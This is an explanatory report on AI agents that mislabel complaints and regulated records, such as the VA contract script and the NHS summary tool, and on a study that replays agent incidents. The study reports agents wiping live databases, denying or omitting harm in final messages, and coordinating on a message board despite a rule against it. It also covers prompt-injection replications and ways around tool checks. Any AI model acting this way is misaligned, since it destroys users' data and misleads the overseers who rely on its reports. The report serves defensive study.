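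The legal deadline for answering a complaint runs from the day the firm receives it, but the firm's software usually starts counting when a person or an AI agent logs it as a complaint. Suppose that on 1 March a customer writes to her bank's agent, "You charged me twice and nobody has sorted it out." The agent logs an enquiry, explains how card payments work and closes the case. The eight-week deadline passes on 26 April without a final response, and her case is missing from the bank's list of overdue complaints because the agent never logged it as a complaint.

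Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* explains that British customers must normally go through the firm's own complaints procedure before taking a case to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The firm's final response would have told the customer about the ombudsman. Without that response, she loses time and may also take the agent's explanation as the end of the matter, even though the missed deadline now allows her to go to the ombudsman.

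The risk that an agent will log complaints as enquiries is inferred from the rules. Moffatt and Cursor's customers dealt with companies in other industries, and the public accounts of Commonwealth Bank's voice bot don't mention misfiled complaints. A firm could check for such breaches by having people reread a random sample of the contacts its agent logged as enquiries.

Ombudsmen have recently said more about customers' use of AI than about firms' use of it. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service expects 228,600 new complaints this year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and names consumers' growing use of AI as one likely reason. Which? reports that up to a third of a sample of recent complaints seemed to be written by AI or with heavy help from it, and that some people replied to a six-page provisional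 decision with more than 200 pages. Submissions like these give firms a reason to have an agent summarise complaints, but also make it easier for the agent to leave out the most important sentence.

Yorkshire Building Society, a British savings and mortgage lender, uses three AI agents to summarise complaints, search policies and past cases, and draft final responses under human oversight, according to ITPro's *Yorkshire Building Society touts customer service gains with AI agents*. The lender estimates that each summary saves seven minutes and each draft saves up to 26 minutes in complex cases. These savings could give staff more time to talk to customers, as the lender says they do, but they don't show how accurate the summaries are.

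This arrangement seems common in British finance. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The firms chose to take part, so the share may be lower across the sector. In October 2026, the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. The FCA could then learn of a large batch of misfiled complaints, but only after the firm has noticed them.

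### Why a high resolution rate can mislead

The Better Business Bureau, a North American organisation that collects complaints about companies, received 33,809 complaints mentioning AI or automation in 2025, up from 25,372 in 2024 and 22,351 in 2023. More than 90% of the nearly 20,000 business reviews that mentioned AI were negative, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026). These figures are hard to interpret because they leave out most of the contacts that went well, and the complaints also cover products and other uses of automation. The customers' written accounts are more informative than the counts. Many couldn't get their problem solved and felt ignored when they failed to reach a person.

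Other customers are glad to avoid the phone. In research for *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services*, by the UK telecoms regulator Ofcom, one participant called automated help "my idea of heaven", but another said that after all the questions "you end up back where you started". Ofcom found that telecoms companies generally restrict what their AI systems may do. These restrictions limit the damage from a wrong action, but they also mean the systems have to hand customers over to a person more often.

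Companies often report the share of contacts that their AI systems handle. Cursor's chief executive said in December 2025 that AI handled 80% of support tickets, according to Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*. Those tickets came from the company's own employees, who can ask a colleague if the answer is wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about customer service. Such a measure also rewards the wrong behaviour if it counts every contact that never reached a person, including calls the bot hung up on.

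Tests of escalation can mislead in a similar way. In a test with 1,000 past contacts, of which 50 needed a person, an agent that never escalates would be right 95% of the time but fail every customer who needed a person. Another agent might pass on 45 of the 50, along with 100 contacts that it could have handled. Its accuracy would be only 89.5%, yet most companies should prefer it, because an unnecessary handoff takes a few minutes of an employee's time, while a missed one can leave a customer without her refund. Testers should therefore report missed and unnecessary handoffs separately.

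Even a well-designed test of the model misses much of what went wrong in these cases. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon note that agent safety benchmarks fix the user's role and measure whether the model behaves safely. They don't vary what the user is told, when the user can stop the agent or whether anyone can undo the result, because the deployer decides those things. A model could pass every escalation test and still transfer callers to a helpline that deletes their callback requests at the end of the day. The deployer would find this failure only by following a sample of customers from their first message until someone solved their problem.

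## When has AI put wrong data into regulated records?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an autonomous agent reclassifying regulated records on a large scale without anyone noticing. This is weak reassurance, because people who read such records usually accept wrong entries as fact.

Some of the organisations that use AI for such work would also struggle to find its errors. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that a watchdog reviewed how the US tax agency had checked the data behind five AI systems and found no testing documentation for four. Managers said they had made the checks but had not prioritised documenting them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, gives its clinical staff two AI chat tools. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools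 for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department's weak oversight created risks for patients and limited its ability to monitor errors, according to FedScoop's summary. If a nurse copies a wrong summary from a chat tool into a chart, the department may not be able to tell whether the tool or the nurse made the mistake.

The nearest documented cases mostly involve simpler systems than agents: classifiers, and assistants that draft an entry for a person to file.

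| Organisation | Type of system | Record | Confirmed false entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctors' practice in London | Assistant | A patient's medical record | Yes |
| Sharp HealthCare, a health system in California | Assistant | Notes on patients' visits | No, a lawsuit alleges false entries |
| Purolea, a drug maker in Michigan | Agent, in the firm's own words | Drug specifications and production records | No, the regulator objected to the lack of review |
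| US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Classifier | Recruits' training category | Yes |
| US Department of Veterans Affairs | Classifier | Values of contracts and a label for cancellation | Yes |
| US National Endowment for the Humanities | Classifier | A subject label for each grant | Yes, in a judge's view |

Only the first three cases concern regulated records in the strict sense. The others concern government files on recruits, contracts and grants, where a wrong label could still change someone's training or funding.

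### A diagnosis from a hospital that doesn't exist

Doctors' practices in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) receive letters from hospitals, and staff enter the important facts in each patient's record. A London practice used Annie, a tool made by Anima Health, to help with this. Annie suggests a summary and a set of codes, which are standard labels for diagnoses. A human reviewer is supposed to check the summary and codes before filing them.

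Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a patient of the practice, a healthy man in his mid-twenties, who received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes. He had never had diabetes and assumed the letter was an administrative error. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, the nurse asked about the diagnosis, and they looked through his medical history together.

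The patient then requested his full record and found an entry marked as generated by Annie, from about the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The entry left out the tonsillitis and described chest pain and shortness of breath, which he had not had, attributing them to probable heart disease. His records also listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. The source given for all this was "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

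That address looks like filler from a sample letter. The model may have invented a typical hospital letter instead of summarising the real one, perhaps because it couldn't read it. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. The postcode was also invented, so a simple program that checked postcodes against a list of real ones would have flagged the document, but it would have missed the same false diagnoses under a real hospital's name and postcode.

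Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said the human reviewer had noticed the mistake and started correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors were "fairly inevitable" if the AI system produced completely inaccurate summaries. The second explanation is more convincing. The reviewer's slip would have done no harm if the draft had been right, and software that discarded a draft once someone began correcting it would have prevented the slip. The practice would also have to reread other entries Annie had drafted to establish that the case was a one-off, and Noble didn't mention doing this.

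The harm in this case was real but small: a brief worry, a needless invitation and a false medical history. It could have been worse if a doctor had relied on the list of drugs in an emergency. Nolan doesn't report whether the practice removed the false entries or whether the screening service took the man off its list.

Another patient, who is suing Sharp HealthCare, also found a disputed entry by reading his own notes. Sharp's clinicians began using an app called Abridge in April 2025 to record exam room conversations and draft medical notes from them. The complaint alleges that the notes falsely documented patients' consent to the recording, according to de Marco (2025) in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. The plaintiff learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July appointment, according to Becker's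 Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

These are allegations, and even if the consent entries are false, they may have come from a fixed sentence in a template rather than from a language model. Either way, a false entry would be unusually damaging, because a hospital relies on the record to prove that a patient agreed.

### Production records that nobody reviewed

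Purolea made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited its factory in October 2025, and the agency published its findings the following April in a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The firm told the inspectors that it used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production records.

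A specification sets the limits that a drug must meet, such as how many bacteria a gram may contain. A master production record is the approved recipe that workers follow for each batch. A mistake in either document does more damage than a mistake in one batch's log because it can affect every batch. If the specification permits ten times too many bacteria, every contaminated batch under that limit passes, and its log correctly shows a pass.

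The FDA objected that nobody at Purolea had given what the AI wrote the review that drug manufacturing rules require, but it did not identify a false entry in the firm's documents. It also found that the firm had sold its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it hadn't known of this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

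Checking an AI's documents for errors might not reveal that a legally required document is missing, since the documents that do exist could all be accurate. The FDA told the firm that if production resumes, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output. This review will reveal a missing document only if that person knows which documents the law requires.

Besides the problems with AI, the inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in Purolea's factory, and the firm had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. The FDA removed what seems to be the AI product's name from the public letter, so outsiders can't tell whether the product was an agent that used tools or a chatbot that answered questions. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter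 to mention AI.

Purolea stopped making and distributing drugs, but its unexpired products were still on the market, and the FDA asked how the firm would verify their quality. The letter documents a serious failure of control but no harm to patients.

### The word "officer" in a résumé

In 2025, ICE was trying to recruit 10,000 officers by the end of the year. Recruits with police experience took four weeks of online training, while the others had to attend an eight-week course at an academy in Georgia. The agency used an AI tool to sort applicants' résumés into these two groups.

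Two unnamed officials told NBC News that the tool put everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" in the experienced group, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. The group included people who had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* reports that it also included people who had worked as compliance officers. A plain keyword search would make the same mistakes, so the case is weak evidence about language models.

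Neither article mentions anyone checking the tool's label before it determined a recruit's training. Staff discovered the error in mid-autumn, more than a month into the recruitment drive. They then began reviewing résumés by hand and sending the affected recruits to the academy.

The officials said that most new applicants had received the wrong label, or at least the "officer" label. They said they didn't know how many recruits had missed training or gone out to make arrests. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, told The Daily Beast that the error affected about 200 of 12,000 hires, or less than 2%, and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without appropriate training. These accounts are compatible if recruits had reached field offices but not yet made arrests. The officials also said that field offices provide more training, which the affected recruits had probably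 received.

The 2% figure makes the tool look more accurate than it was. The department expected more than 85% of the new hires to be experienced officers, and a tool that labels almost everyone an officer will label them correctly. The tool could make this mistake only with the other recruits, who would number at most 1,800, so the 200 mislabelled hires were at least 11% of that group.

A wrong label could also have led to a weaker background check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that recruits with police experience faced less scrutiny in their checks, but neither ICE nor the officials have confirmed that the mislabelled recruits were treated the same way. If they were, one word in a résumé reduced both their vetting and their training. In July 2026, the agency lengthened its academy training and told past graduates to attend more, a much broader correction than recalling 200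 people.

### Contracts and grants sorted by undefined words

In February 2025, a presidential order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, worked on the VA's review for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. On his second day, he wrote the first version of a script to flag contracts, with help from AI. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, later obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts.

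The script gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the total value, and in a second pass decided whether the VA could cancel the contract, or "munch" it, as Lavingia put it. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A contract can mention several sums, and the model sometimes picked the wrong one. The correct values were already available in public databases.

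In the second pass, Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but didn't explain which services a hospital depends on. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several steps removed from patients. For another contract, it marked every field "not found", then classified the contract as administrative support and labelled it "munchable". ProPublica read the whole document and found that the contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

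The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said that people reviewed the list before cancelling anything and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. The VA also described several rounds of review by its employees. Staff who spoke to ProPublica anonymously said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters, which leaves little room to explain why a hospital needs ceiling lifts. It isn't clear whether this limit applied to contracts on his list.

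ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts flagged by the model, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This doesn't show that the flags led people to cancel them. It's also hard to tell how many flagged contracts the VA kept. Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655 cancellations, dozens more than on the lists the VA had disclosed, which also contained significant errors, according to ProPublica. Those errors may have nothing to do with the script.

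DOGE employees used a similar method on grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research and writing. The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants in 2025. The recipients' lawsuits revealed the method. The grants were worth more than $100 million, according to The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026).

For each grant, DOGE employees asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration wanted to stop funding. Each answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The Miami Herald reported that one employee testified he had not defined DEI in his prompts and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted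 the term. The answers went into a spreadsheet alongside the agency staff's recommendations. One project labelled as DEI was an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, according to PBS.

In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters, but didn't order it to pay the grants immediately. Her ruling didn't depend on whether ChatGPT's labels were right, because DOGE had no authority over the grants and cancelling them for their viewpoint was unlawful. In a passage quoted by The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, she also wrote that it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred what its users wanted and supplied "rationales".

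The VA script had a similar bias. ProPublica found that all the corrections of past errors in Lavingia's prompt addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. He recalled that someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. If users correct only one kind of mistake, a classifier will make more of the other kind, and its errors will not cancel out over thousands of records.

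### How a reclassification could stay silent

A hypothetical case combines these weaknesses. A company sells a blood-pressure tablet in the European Union. It must report serious suspected side effects to the authorities within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90 days. A side effect counts as serious if it meets any of several criteria, such as putting the patient in hospital. The company's staff have applied these criteria inconsistently, so a manager asks an AI agent to go through 12,000 old reports and make the seriousness labels consistent.

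In 300 of the reports, a patient fainted and spent the night in an emergency department. Staff had counted this as a hospital stay and marked the reports "serious". The manager's instructions don't make clear whether it counts as one, just as DOGE's prompts didn't make clear what DEI or direct patient care meant. A new employee would probably ask a colleague, but the agent has a task to finish and can continue under either reading.

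The agent decides that a night in an emergency department is not a hospital stay, changes all 300 labels to "not serious", and adds a sensible explanation to each. The field has no value for "unclear", so a close call is recorded the same way as an obvious one. The model at the VA likewise gave a fluent reason for cancelling the ceiling-lift contract, though it had no information about the contract.

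The invented company's database automatically checks the format of each entry. It would reject a misspelled label or an empty field, but it accepts all 300 changes because "not serious" is one of the two permitted values. A contract value of $34 million is also valid. A check across the whole set of contracts would have been more useful there, since it is suspicious for about 1,100 contracts to have the same value. The company could similarly count the changes in each direction. If the agent moved 300 reports from "serious" to "not serious" and none the other way, it probably applied a new rule rather than just correcting random mistakes.

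Other programs now use the new labels, so the company's safety chart shows fewer serious cases of fainting and the tablet appears to have become safer. Staff check the old reports when they label new ones, and they start giving themselves 90 days to report patients who faint. Even if someone later restores the 300 labels, the chart may already be in a presentation to the company's doctors, and the authorities will have received the new reports late.

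The change goes unnoticed because the people it affects can't see it. The patients don't know that their reports have labels, just as a bank customer doesn't know that an agent has logged her complaint as an enquiry. The database may keep a history of every change, but the history shows an authorised program making permitted edits. Somebody would have to reread the original reports to find the mistake.

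Copied data can be hard to correct, as the British government found with its border records, although there is no indication that AI caused the errors. In October 2024, the Home Office introduced Helios, a system that draws on data from other sources. A dedicated team had previously corrected mistakes in real time, but staff now had to ask the owner of the source data to correct them, with no proper procedure for doing so. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border*, wrong entries led officers to stop people for additional checks. The Home Office took more than a year to set up a temporary reporting system. By the following March, officers had reported 6,500 problems and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. None of the people stopped had complained, perhaps because nobody had told them the real reason for the checks.

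### How often do AI systems get records wrong?

None of the cases above gives a reliable error rate. Nolan doesn't report how many documents Annie had summarised, and ProPublica doesn't report how many of the 1,100 values at the VA were wrong or how many contracts the script had read in total.

Tests of AI scribes, which listen to a doctor's appointment and draft the notes, come closer to measuring how often AI records wrong data. Ontario's auditor general reported in May 2026 on 20 scribes tested with simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Nine fabricated information and suggested treatment steps that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

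It would be wrong to conclude that 60% of AI-written notes contain the wrong drug, because the 12 are products, not notes. If every scribe gets the drug wrong in a share *p* of conversations, and each handles *n* conversations, the expected share of scribes that make at least one such error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For this to equal 60%, *p* must be about 37% if each scribe handles two conversations, or about 9% if each handles ten. Even 9% would be alarming in a clinic. The formula also assumes all scribes are equally good, but a buyer mainly wants to know which eight recorded the right drug.

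Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, said the errors occurred while the province was reviewing the scribes, not during real appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The errors therefore demonstrate that the scribes can fail, but there is no documented harm to a patient. A scribe that records the wrong drug in a staged conversation may well do the same in a real appointment, when the patient is ill and the room is noisy.

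The Ontario figures can't be applied to coding, in which a person or program translates a description into a standard label. A scribe's notes can be checked against a recording of what the doctor said, but coding requires interpretation, and two trained people may choose different codes for the same chart or disagree about whether a side effect was serious. A fair test of a model on medical, side-effect or financial records would need answers that several experts had agreed on. Other experts should then take the same test, because a 5% error rate would be an improvement only if people got more than 5% wrong. The kinds of error also matter, because an agent that misreads a rule can repeat the mistake across a whole archive in an afternoon, affecting far more records than one person handles.

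Human review might remove many of these errors, but Ontario's auditor found that users didn't have to confirm they had checked the AI-generated notes, and recommended that the software require this confirmation (CP24, 2026). That would at least show who had accepted each note. It would not have protected the patient in London, whose reviewer had read the summary and knew it was wrong, but saved it by accident.

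## Would current models repeat these mistakes, and what prevents them?

Developers release new models every few months, so today's agents may no longer make the mistakes behind incidents from 2025. In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M tested this by rebuilding reported incidents offline with current models in the agent's place and counting how often the harm happened again. It still happened often, though some protections stopped it almost entirely. One of the best was having the agent ask the user first, but that result depended on a simulated user who was much more careful than real people seem to be.

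### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

Incident reports usually attribute the harm to something in the agent's surroundings, which the researchers call the hazard. In the Replit case, the hazard was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. The rebuilt version of the case is a small code repository under a code freeze, and a user complains that the search for executives in a demo app is broken. The fact that the test and live versions share one database is mentioned in a text file in the repository. The test suite starts by recreating the table of executives in that database, so an agent that repairs the search and runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 live records.

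The researchers also made a matched control, a second copy whose tests use a temporary database. The complaint, the freeze and the reason to run the tests stay the same. Each model works through both copies several times, and the experiment estimates this difference for each model:

effect of the hazard = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

Suppose a model wipes the records in 60% of sessions with the shared database and in none with the temporary one. The two copies differ only in the database, so apart from chance, the difference of 60 percentage points must be the effect of the database.

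After each session, a program checks whether the records still exist. It does not rely on the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message denied the harm or didn't mention it. A scripted reckless agent was also run through both copies. It had to cause harm in the first, to show that an agent could fail the test, and no harm in the second.

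Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, while all 15 control sessions kept them. But the models differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna, one of two OpenAI models in the experiment, kept the records in all 6 of its main sessions and in 60 repeats, so the other four models together must have wiped them in more than half of theirs.

### How often the harm came back

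The full experiment has 108 replications of 96 incidents. When the hazard was present, the five models caused harm in 18% (GPT-5.6-luna) to 33% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) of sessions. No model caused harm in more than 1% of control sessions.

These figures show how well the model itself protects a company once a hazard is present, not how often it fails in everyday work. Every replication contains a hazard that has already led an agent to make a mistake, and most jobs contain none. DeepSeek's model could work for months without deleting anything if a firm's tests used a separate database.

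A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did somewhat better. On 63 of the replications, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. It caused no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had. Its results on the full set are unknown because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the remaining 45 replications and a set-up error removed the other 15. The researchers also didn't test Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, which were in use by July 2026.

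Models seem to have improved most at resisting planted instructions. In twelve replications of published prompt-injection attacks on real products, the five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused none in 138 sessions with planted text of any kind, but did harm in 26% of the sessions with no attacker. But when a user asked for a tool that was itself malicious, the agents usually installed it and followed its instructions, and harm rates ranged from 49% to 73%.

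### What the 89% includes

The paper's most quotable figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications. This doesn't mean that current models repeat 89% of incidents:

| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five current models caused the harm in the main runs | 57 |
| Only an older or weaker model caused it | 23 |
| A model caused it after the researchers changed the replication | 16 |
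| No model caused it | 12 |

The first three rows total 96 of 108, or 89%. Current models account for 57 of the 108 in the main runs, or 53%, and one harmful session was enough to count. The statistical evidence that the blamed hazard caused the harm was strong in 32.

The older models included Llama-3.1-8B, which repeated a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer that no current model made. For the 16 changed replications, the researchers gave the agent more turns, removed something the report didn't mention or added a missing detail of the product. One such detail is that the product displays images in the agent's reply, which some attacks need because loading the image sends data to the attacker. The controls received the same changes, which keeps the comparison fair. But the researchers changed only replications that had failed, so the changes could raise the total but not lower it. The 89%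 is good evidence that most reports describe something that can happen. Whether it can happen with the models the researchers tested is better indicated by the 53%.

Amazon's Kiro deletion is among the 12 cases that no model repeated, at least in the version built around cloud tools. The published accounts describe the deletion but little of what Kiro had read or done beforehand, so the researchers had to guess at those details. Their failure to reproduce the deletion doesn't contradict either Amazon's account or the Financial Times's.

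### How far the results reach

All the replications use invented data, and nearly all run in one simple program that passes commands between the model and its tools. Commercial products add instructions and safeguards that might prevent some of the harm. To check, the researchers ran ten replications, mostly of deletions, in two coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. The same models had caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions in the simple program, so the simple program doesn't seem to have exaggerated the danger much.

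All six harmful sessions came from one incident. Apple's iCloud can keep a document online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. When asked to reorganise a folder, the agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, so the documents were lost. In the Replit replication, both products stopped to ask for permission.

Language models also wrote the replications, which makes any single result less certain. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall rate of harm was almost the same, at 11 of 30 sessions compared with 11 of 33 in the originals. But the two versions agreed for only 6 of the 11 incidents on whether the harm recurred. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident. Seven replications also had no clean control, including 5 of the 32 with strong statistical evidence.

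The replications barely cover customer service. In five of them, an agent has customer records, a refund tool and outgoing mail, and is counted as causing harm if it refunds too much, sends unwanted email or states a false policy, as Cursor's support bot did. Across all settings, only four replications concern invented facts. GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 19% of those sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20%, while the other three models caused none. With only four replications, these percentages could easily change. No harm check tests whether an agent recognises a complaint or passes a frustrated customer to a person, although failures to do so were the main ones at the Social Security Administration.

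There are no replications of regulated records, so an agent that passes every deletion test might still relabel 300 patients' reports.

### Why agents miss the hazard, and what a warning does

To learn why the agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time and ran the sessions again. They used 7 to 11 replications per model, in which that model had already caused harm at least twice in three attempts. This explains the very high starting rate:

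| Change | Sessions that ended in harm, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A note that doesn't mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| A safe way to do the task, which the task doesn't mention | 67% to 100% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The safe way named in the task | 17% to 60% |
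| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

The notes appeared after each tool output. In the Replit case, the full warning said that the tests drop the production database. With warnings like this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. An irrelevant note of the same length made almost no difference, so the interruption alone doesn't explain why the agents were more careful.

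The agents often had the facts but didn't connect them to the task. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard.

Warnings have two limits. First, somebody has to know about the hazard to write one, and a company that knows its tests delete live data should give the tests another database. Warnings make more sense for dangers that a company can't remove, or for the makers of a tool that can detect a risky setting. Second, some models continue despite a warning. When the researchers replayed the harmful step itself, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still took it in 22 of 49 sessions under every change they tried, including a warning immediately before the step, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49.

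### Protections that companies had already tried

About half of the replications also ran with protections from the original reports or the vendors' repairs. For three of the four kinds, the researchers then tried to get around the protection by changing the form of the hazard. Adding up the five models' sessions gives:

| Protection | Harm with the protection | Harm after the researchers adapted to it |
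|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as spending caps and lists of forbidden commands | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The rows cover different incidents, so small differences between them mean little.

Checks on tools fail when they are based on the form of an action. One check blocked the pages a website had listed as off limits. When the researchers moved the data to an unlisted page, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. A more exact check can fix this kind of weakness. In another replication, a tool changed after the user approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description.

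Data-flow tracking records where information came from, even after it is copied. If an agent copies salaries into a file called "summary", the system can still trace the numbers to their source and block them from leaving the company. This works well against leaks but would probably do less against a deletion like Replit's, since an agent can drop a table without sending data anywhere.

Leaving a service out of the agents' configuration also worked better than a rule against using it. One replication rebuilt the first stage of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In that stage, OpenAI's test agents had started coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. In the replication, 39 of 50 agents that couldn't finish their task posted on the board despite a rule against messaging other agents. When the configuration listed a read-only site instead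 of the board, none of 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running.

### Confirmation depends on who confirms

The simulated user had no deadline, read each request and approved only what the task had asked for. Each model also had only 27 sessions with confirmation, and a true harm rate of up to about 12% could produce no harm in that many. How confirmation affects task completion is unclear. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with it and 94 of 234 without, while the other four models completed a larger share with it, but on a different mix of tasks.

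Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users tire of permission requests and pay less and less attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than the founder of PocketOS, so people may do better with their own data. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish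 the result, because it was replacing these requests with its own automated check. But the decline within a session would be expected from approval fatigue.

Developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the code.

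Knowing about past incidents doesn't seem to make developers more careful. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of themselves, so it can't establish what caused the difference.

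Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone through automatically, often because the user faced hundreds of requests per session. Refusing requests isn't always effective either. After a participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several, the agent tried another approach, and the participant could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

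### Requests that show the consequence

Part of the problem is that an agent's requests are hard to judge. Suppose a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send them "report.csv". The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, but the file contains raw invoices that the agent copied several steps earlier.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests:

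| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly went with better decisions, though the difference between the log and the arranged version could be chance. Even with the best version, volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They knew that checking was their job, and half of their requests were unsafe, which should have kept them alert. An engineer who hasn't seen a dangerous request for a month has much less reason to spend 33 seconds checking the next request.

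Like a human reviewer, an automated approver can misjudge a command that it reads but doesn't run, though it doesn't get tired. For example, "make clean" normally removes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on another file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment. Caper records which files changed and what the command tried to send, and a language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state.

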